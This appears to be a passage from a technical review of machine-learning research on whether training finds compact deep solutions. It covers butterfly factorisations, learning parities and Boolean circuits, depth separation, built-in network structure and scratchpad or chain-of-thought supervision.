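Gradient descent is unnecessary if the pattern and the reordering are known. In *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) proved that a matrix with an exact butterfly factorisation has only one such factorisation, apart from rescaling between the layers, and gave an algorithm that recovers it.

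The four-sample DFT shows how the algorithm works. Take the entries in the rows for X₁ and X₃ and the columns for x₁ and x₃. They form the block

```
−i   i
 i  −i
```

which is the column (−i, i) multiplied by the row (1, −1). The column contains two weights of the last butterfly, and the row contains two weights of the first. The other three blocks split in the same way, and together they give both layers. For larger matrices, the algorithm splits the matrix into two factors and then splits those factors again until only butterflies remain. Its running time grows as n², like that of multiplying the dense matrix by a single vector.

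In *Fast learning of fast transforms, with guarantees* (2022), Le, Zheng and colleagues tested this method on the DFT with nine butterflies and found it faster and more accurate than gradient training. It also performed better when they added noise to the matrix, but it did not yet have a guarantee for matrices without an exact factorisation.

Le, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave an error guarantee in *Butterfly Factorization with Error Guarantees*. With a suitable order of splitting, the error of their improved algorithm is at most √(log₂ n − 1) times the smallest error any butterfly factorisation can achieve. For n = 1,024, that is a factor of three. They also tested several methods on the Hadamard matrix of that size, which has a butterfly factorisation and needs no reordering. Gradient training took several orders of magnitude longer but came close to machine precision, so it can work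 well when the pattern is fixed.

Persson, Beckman and colleagues (2026), in *A recursive butterfly factorization with optimality guarantees*, gave a simpler recursive algorithm with a guarantee of the same order. They also analysed a version for matrices whose entries are not directly available. This version needs only the matrix's products with √n vectors, up to logarithmic factors, but its error can be larger, up to the order of n^(1/4) times the best possible.

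These guarantees depend on the special structure of butterflies. Zheng and colleagues note that for an arbitrary pattern of nonzero weights, finding the best values is NP-hard even with two layers, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The algorithms also need to know the right reordering of rows and columns. In *Factorisation butterfly par identification algorithmique de blocs de rang un*, Zheng, Puy and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters on an eight-by-eight matrix with a random butterfly factorisation. The rows and columns can each be grouped in 315 relevant ways, and only one of the 99,225 combinations gave zero error. With 16 rows there are more than 638 million groupings, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. They proposed a method that looks for the right groups by clustering similar rows and columns, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. Le and colleagues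 conjecture that the problem is hard in general when the reordering is unknown.

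## Which compact solutions are learned, and with what help

Nye and Saxe ended with a "performance paradox": training failed to find compact solutions that are known to exist, yet deep networks work very well in practice. They listed three possible explanations, all of which could be partly true. Some compositional functions may be easy to learn even though others are not. Depth may help for a different reason, such as removing noise repeatedly. Or deep learning may rely on special architectures that already contain the right structure.

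### Gates that correlate with the answer

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, looked for a property that separates compositional functions that are easy to learn from those that are hard. Their target functions are binary trees of gates, including the XOR tree, in which each gate computes some function of two bits. Their network has the same tree structure, with a small ReLU network in place of each gate. The wiring is correct from the start, as in Nye and Saxe's follow-up experiment, and the network has to learn what each gate computes.

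Training goes one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the inputs. The algorithm averages the layer's outputs, adjusts the layer's weights so that this average predicts the final answer, then freezes the layer and moves up. In effect, the small network for each gate trains separately to predict the final answer from two bits. It cannot predict the answer well, but it can still learn the correct gate. Suppose that gate is OR, and an output of 1 makes a final answer of 1 somewhat more likely. Training then pushes the small network's output up for the three input pairs that OR maps to 1 and down for the remaining pair, so it learns OR.

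Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that this procedure recovers the whole circuit with high probability if the input bits are independent and every gate that matters correlates with the answer. The correlation must be strong enough that, with bits written as +1 and −1, the average product of the gate's output and the answer exceeds the average answer in absolute value by some margin Δ. The number of examples and steps grows only polynomially with the number of bits and with 1/Δ.

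The condition can fail for parity. The parity of five ±1 bits is y = x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. Multiplying y by the output of a gate that computes x₁x₂ gives x₃x₄x₅, because each squared bit is 1. If the bits are fair, this product averages zero, and training pushes the gate towards the same output for all four input pairs. If each bit is instead +1 three times out of four, it averages 0.5, and the product averages 0.5³ = 0.125. The average of y is only 0.03, and a few hundred examples are enough to reveal the difference. For the parity of 32 bits with the same bias, however, the product averages 0.5³⁰, or about one billionth, and detecting it takes on the order of 2⁶⁰ examples, about a billion billion.

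Biased bits therefore help only when the parity involves few of them. For a parity of log₂ n bits out of n, such as 10 out of 1,024, Δ shrinks only as a power of n. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that their algorithm learns such parities in polynomial time if every bit has at least some fixed bias. They saw a similar effect when they used ordinary training to teach a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons the parity of 5 bits out of 128. With fair bits, training failed completely. When each bit was 1 with probability 0.6, the network reached perfect accuracy, although each relevant bit had a correlation of only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 with the answer. The function and the network were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference on its own.

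Trees of AND and OR gates can be much easier to learn. For each such tree, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a distribution of inputs. To sample from it, one flips a coin to set the final answer, picks at random a pair of inputs for which the top gate gives that answer, and continues down the tree in the same way. Each level multiplies the correlation with the answer by 2/3, so with 32 bits and five levels, every input bit still has a correlation of 0.13, and the algorithm recovers the tree exactly. Training finds a deep solution here without starting near it, though it is given the correct wiring and inputs that suit the circuit.

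It is less clear whether natural data have this property. As a first check, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network on a single patch of 3 by 3 pixels from each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

### Staircases and parities of a few bits

Fair bits are less of a problem if the function contains easier pieces. A staircase function is a sum of parities in which each term adds one bit to the previous term, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Because x₁ correlates with the sum, training can find it first, then add one bit to reach x₁x₂ and another to reach x₁x₂x₃. With 100 input bits, a search in this order tries at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 candidates, while a direct search for x₁x₂x₃ may have to try all 161,700 triples. *Position* cites a 2021 proof by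 Emmanuel Abbe and others that layer-by-layer gradient descent on networks with a specialised design learns staircase functions in polynomial time.

Networks can also learn a parity without such steps if it involves few enough bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen kinds of network, starting from ordinary random weights, on the parity of k unknown bits among n uniformly random bits, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. In every setting, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical minimum for methods that work from noisy averages. Further runs, with batches of at least 16, also succeeded with only k hidden neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity. Training therefore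 found a compact solution, though a shallow one.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the gradient steadily increases the weights on the relevant bits from the beginning, while the error hardly changes. The evidence is against the network finding the answer by random search, because none of a million runs succeeded unusually early and the time to success depended mainly on the starting weights.

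The computation needed rises quickly with k. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, but 264,566,400 ways to choose 5 out of 128, the case in which Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's network failed with fair bits. Barak and colleagues also report a problem that training one layer at a time cannot solve but training all the layers together can. So a correlation between each gate and the answer makes learning easier, but ordinary training can sometimes succeed without it.

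### Targets that shallow networks cannot approximate

Gradient descent has particular trouble learning the functions for which depth matters most in principle, those that shallow networks fail on altogether. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, showed this for the Cantor set, a fractal made by repeatedly removing the middle third of each remaining piece of a line segment. The network must decide whether a point is still in the set after n rounds. A deep network can do this with few neurons by folding the pieces on top of each other, while a shallow network needs exponentially many.

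Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. If many come from the large early gaps, a shallow network can get much of the answer right. In experiments with a two-dimensional version of this case, deep networks reached almost zero error and did better than shallower ones. If all the negative examples come from the smallest gaps and n is large enough, the gradient at a random start is zero with high probability. The untrained network's output is a straight line across each tiny interval, so the positive and negative examples there cancel. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, in general, gradient training of a deep network fails if shallow networks can do no better than guessing.

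*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this conjecture. If networks with two hidden layers can do at most negligibly better than guessing on some target, then gradient descent on a deeper network barely lowers the loss in any polynomial number of steps. In the proof, the derivative of the deeper network's output with respect to each weight is a fairly smooth function of the input, so a wide enough network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If the target correlates with none of these two-hidden-layer networks, it correlates with none of the derivatives either, so the gradient contains almost no information about the target.

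Malach and colleagues' theorem applies to the sawtooth with about 2ⁿ teeth, a standard example of the power of depth. A network with n layers can represent it, but gradient descent cannot learn it. The theorem assumes exact gradients, standard random starting weights, smooth activation functions and a fixed number of uniformly distributed inputs. It does not cover training on one example at a time, where Abbe and Sandon's construction shows that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm.

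The condition is also easy to meet, because a slight advantage over guessing is enough. For some AND/OR trees, a network with one hidden layer and bounded weights needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the cube root of n. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's layer-by-layer algorithm still learns these trees on the distributions they constructed, where a single input bit predicts the answer better than chance.

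This theorem cannot explain the failures Nye and Saxe report, because a shallow ReLU network can compute parity exactly and a single linear layer can compute the Fourier transform.

### Targets for which depth saves examples

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, proved that networks with two hidden layers can learn certain layered functions from relatively few examples. The input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The target function projects the input onto d^ε hidden directions, with ε between 0 and 1, applies a polynomial to each projection, adds the results into a single number h, and outputs g(h) for some function g. The first layer learns the directions, the second learns h, and the output weights fit g, so each stage leaves a lower-dimensional problem for the next.

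One of their examples has √d directions, a cubic polynomial and an S-shaped g. They estimate that a network with two hidden layers learns the whole function from about d^1.5 training examples. With that many, a network with one hidden layer learns only a cubic approximation, and it needs about d³ to do better. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 training examples compared with a million.

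The proof covers staged training, in which each layer trains separately and the second takes a single large step. It also requires g and the polynomial to have low-order parts that gradient descent can detect, which excludes parity-like targets such as the sign of the product of three such numbers h. In simulations, ordinary training of all the layers together showed a similar benefit from depth. The network in the theorem needs fewer training examples but is not compact, since each hidden layer has more than d^1.5 neurons for √d directions and a cubic polynomial.

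In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026), Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues studied targets whose hidden features are polynomials of the whole input. In the simplest case, d^ε quadratic features feed into another quadratic function, so the target has degree four. Kernel methods, which ignore the composition, need about d⁴ examples, while a method that learns the features first should need about d^(2+ε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.3, that is roughly 40,000 examples instead of 100 million.

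Tabanelli and colleagues use a two-stage method rather than gradient descent, and they have not yet fully proved that it achieves this saving. The first stage computes a matrix of averages weighted by the labels and estimates the features from its leading eigenvectors. The second stage computes a similar matrix from the estimated features and uses the whole matrix as its estimate of the upper quadratic function. For ε below 1/3, they proved that the first matrix is accurate along the true features, and that the second stage works if given those features exactly. They conjecture that the eigenvectors recover the features, and their simulations support this.

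### Depth as repeated removal of noise

Nye and Saxe mention noise removal only briefly, citing a 2016 paper by Kadmon and Sompolinsky on a solvable model of deep networks, and did not test it. The idea is that each layer makes a noisy signal slightly cleaner, so many layers could achieve what one cannot, even if the target has no hierarchy of parts.

The work on layered targets comes close to this idea. Dandi and colleagues describe depth as a "progressive filter" because each stage discards directions of the input that do not affect the answer. But their targets are compositional, so we can't separate the benefit of filtering from the benefit of composition in their results. The XOR tree also combines the two, since its steep sigmoids keep small errors from building up between gates. A clean test would need a target without compositional structure on which deep networks still outperform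 shallow ones. Such a target may be hard to find, because *Position* proves that every efficiently computable function is compositional.

### Structure built into the network

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, are the best-known example of built-in structure. Each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and later layers combine these patches into larger regions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 3,000 connections if each neuron takes three neighbouring values as input, compared with a million if each takes 1,000. The neurons usually also share one set of weights, so there are only three weights to learn. *Position* attributes the success of convolutional networks to their local connections, which force the network to compute a function made of parts with few inputs each. It says weight sharing is not essential to that success.

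*Position*, by Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Dubach and Poggio, argues that compositional structure is central to explaining deep learning, but accepts that a compact representation may not be learnable. It cites a 1986 result by Goldreich and others that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as much of cryptography assumes, then no efficient algorithm can learn every small Boolean circuit from inputs and outputs alone. All these circuits are compositional, so a learner needs help beyond compositional structure. Local connections provide that help for images. For other kinds of data, Danhofer and colleagues say that the right structure is generally hard to build in. They suggest that transformers, the networks behind most language models, may acquire it during training by learning which few earlier items to use at each step.

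Dao and colleagues recovered the FFT with built-in connections, but in Nye and Saxe's follow-up experiment, built-in connections were not enough to learn parity. Layer-by-layer training would not have worked there either, because when the input bits are fair coin flips, every gate below the top one has zero correlation with the full parity.

### Training on the intermediate steps

Intermediate supervision, which Nye and Saxe did not list, means training on the correct results of the steps as well as the final answer. According to *Position*, any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if it is decomposed into small functions and there are training examples for each one. For parity, each small function is an XOR gate, which has only four possible inputs.

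Nye later worked on this kind of training with language models. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write the steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. One task was to evaluate polynomials of degree three or less, with integer coefficients and inputs between −10 and 10. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad lists the values of the terms, −7, 7 and 5, and the model then gives the total, 5. The task used 10,000 polynomials for training and 2,000 for testing.

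| | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples in the prompt (137 billion parameters) | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Further training on the task (8 billion parameters) | 31.8% | 50.7% |

A scratchpad also lets the model do more computation when it answers. This extra computation must explain the gain from worked examples in the prompt, because the model's weights did not change. The gain after further training may come from both the extra computation and the supervision of the steps. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits. Even the largest model, with a billion parameters, failed to learn the task without a scratchpad, but large enough models learned it with one and could also add some longer numbers.

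Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved how much intermediate supervision can help in learning the parity of k hidden bits out of d. Gradient descent cannot learn this function efficiently from final answers alone if k grows in proportion to d. Their simplified one-layer transformer writes out the k − 1 results of an XOR tree one after another. For each result, it takes a weighted average of earlier values and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the average covers only two values, a and b, then φ((a + b)/2) = ab, which is their XOR, so training only has to find which two values to average.

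At first, all earlier values have equal weight. Training supplies the correct earlier results at each step (teacher forcing) and compares the new result with its correct value. The gradient then depends on averages of the product of the correct result and two earlier values. For the right pair, this product is always 1, so a two-bit XOR that had no correlation with the final parity correlates perfectly with its own label. For any other pair, the product is +1 and −1 about equally often, and its average over 100,000 examples is typically about 0.003 in size. With somewhat more than d² examples, one large gradient step puts nearly all the weight on the right pair for every gate at once.

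Without teacher forcing, the model builds on its own earlier results, and mistakes in the lower gates spoil the training of the higher ones. Kim and Suzuki proved that log₂ k updates (five for k = 32) are still enough if the model blocks each level of the tree until the levels below it work. Training still compares every step with its correct value.

They also ran experiments with smaller steps, using 100,000 strings of 64 bits. For k = 32, training on the final answer alone failed, and extra layers did not help. Training on every step, without teacher forcing or blocking, reduced the errors in the steps but left the final answer no better than a guess. Adding either teacher forcing or blocking let the model learn the parity. Training here had to find the connections for a fixed gate, whereas in Nye and Saxe's follow-up experiment it had to find the gates for fixed connections. It found the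 connections only when it had labels for the steps.

Intermediate labels should also help a network learn the Fourier transform, though Nye and Saxe did not try them. In their experiment, infinitely many combinations of layer matrices gave the same product. If the data included the correct values after every butterfly, each layer would have its own inputs and targets, which would determine its matrix. The FFT would then be the only exact solution, so training would not need a sparsity penalty.

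Supplying these labels usually requires already knowing the compact solution. For computer programs, Nye and colleagues could generate them automatically by running the program and recording its variables after each line. On simple synthetic programs, training on these records raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. With only 374 human-written programming problems to train on, using the records lowered accuracy from 10% to 5%. Training with the records became more accurate than training without them only after the researchers added more programs, including some written by the model.
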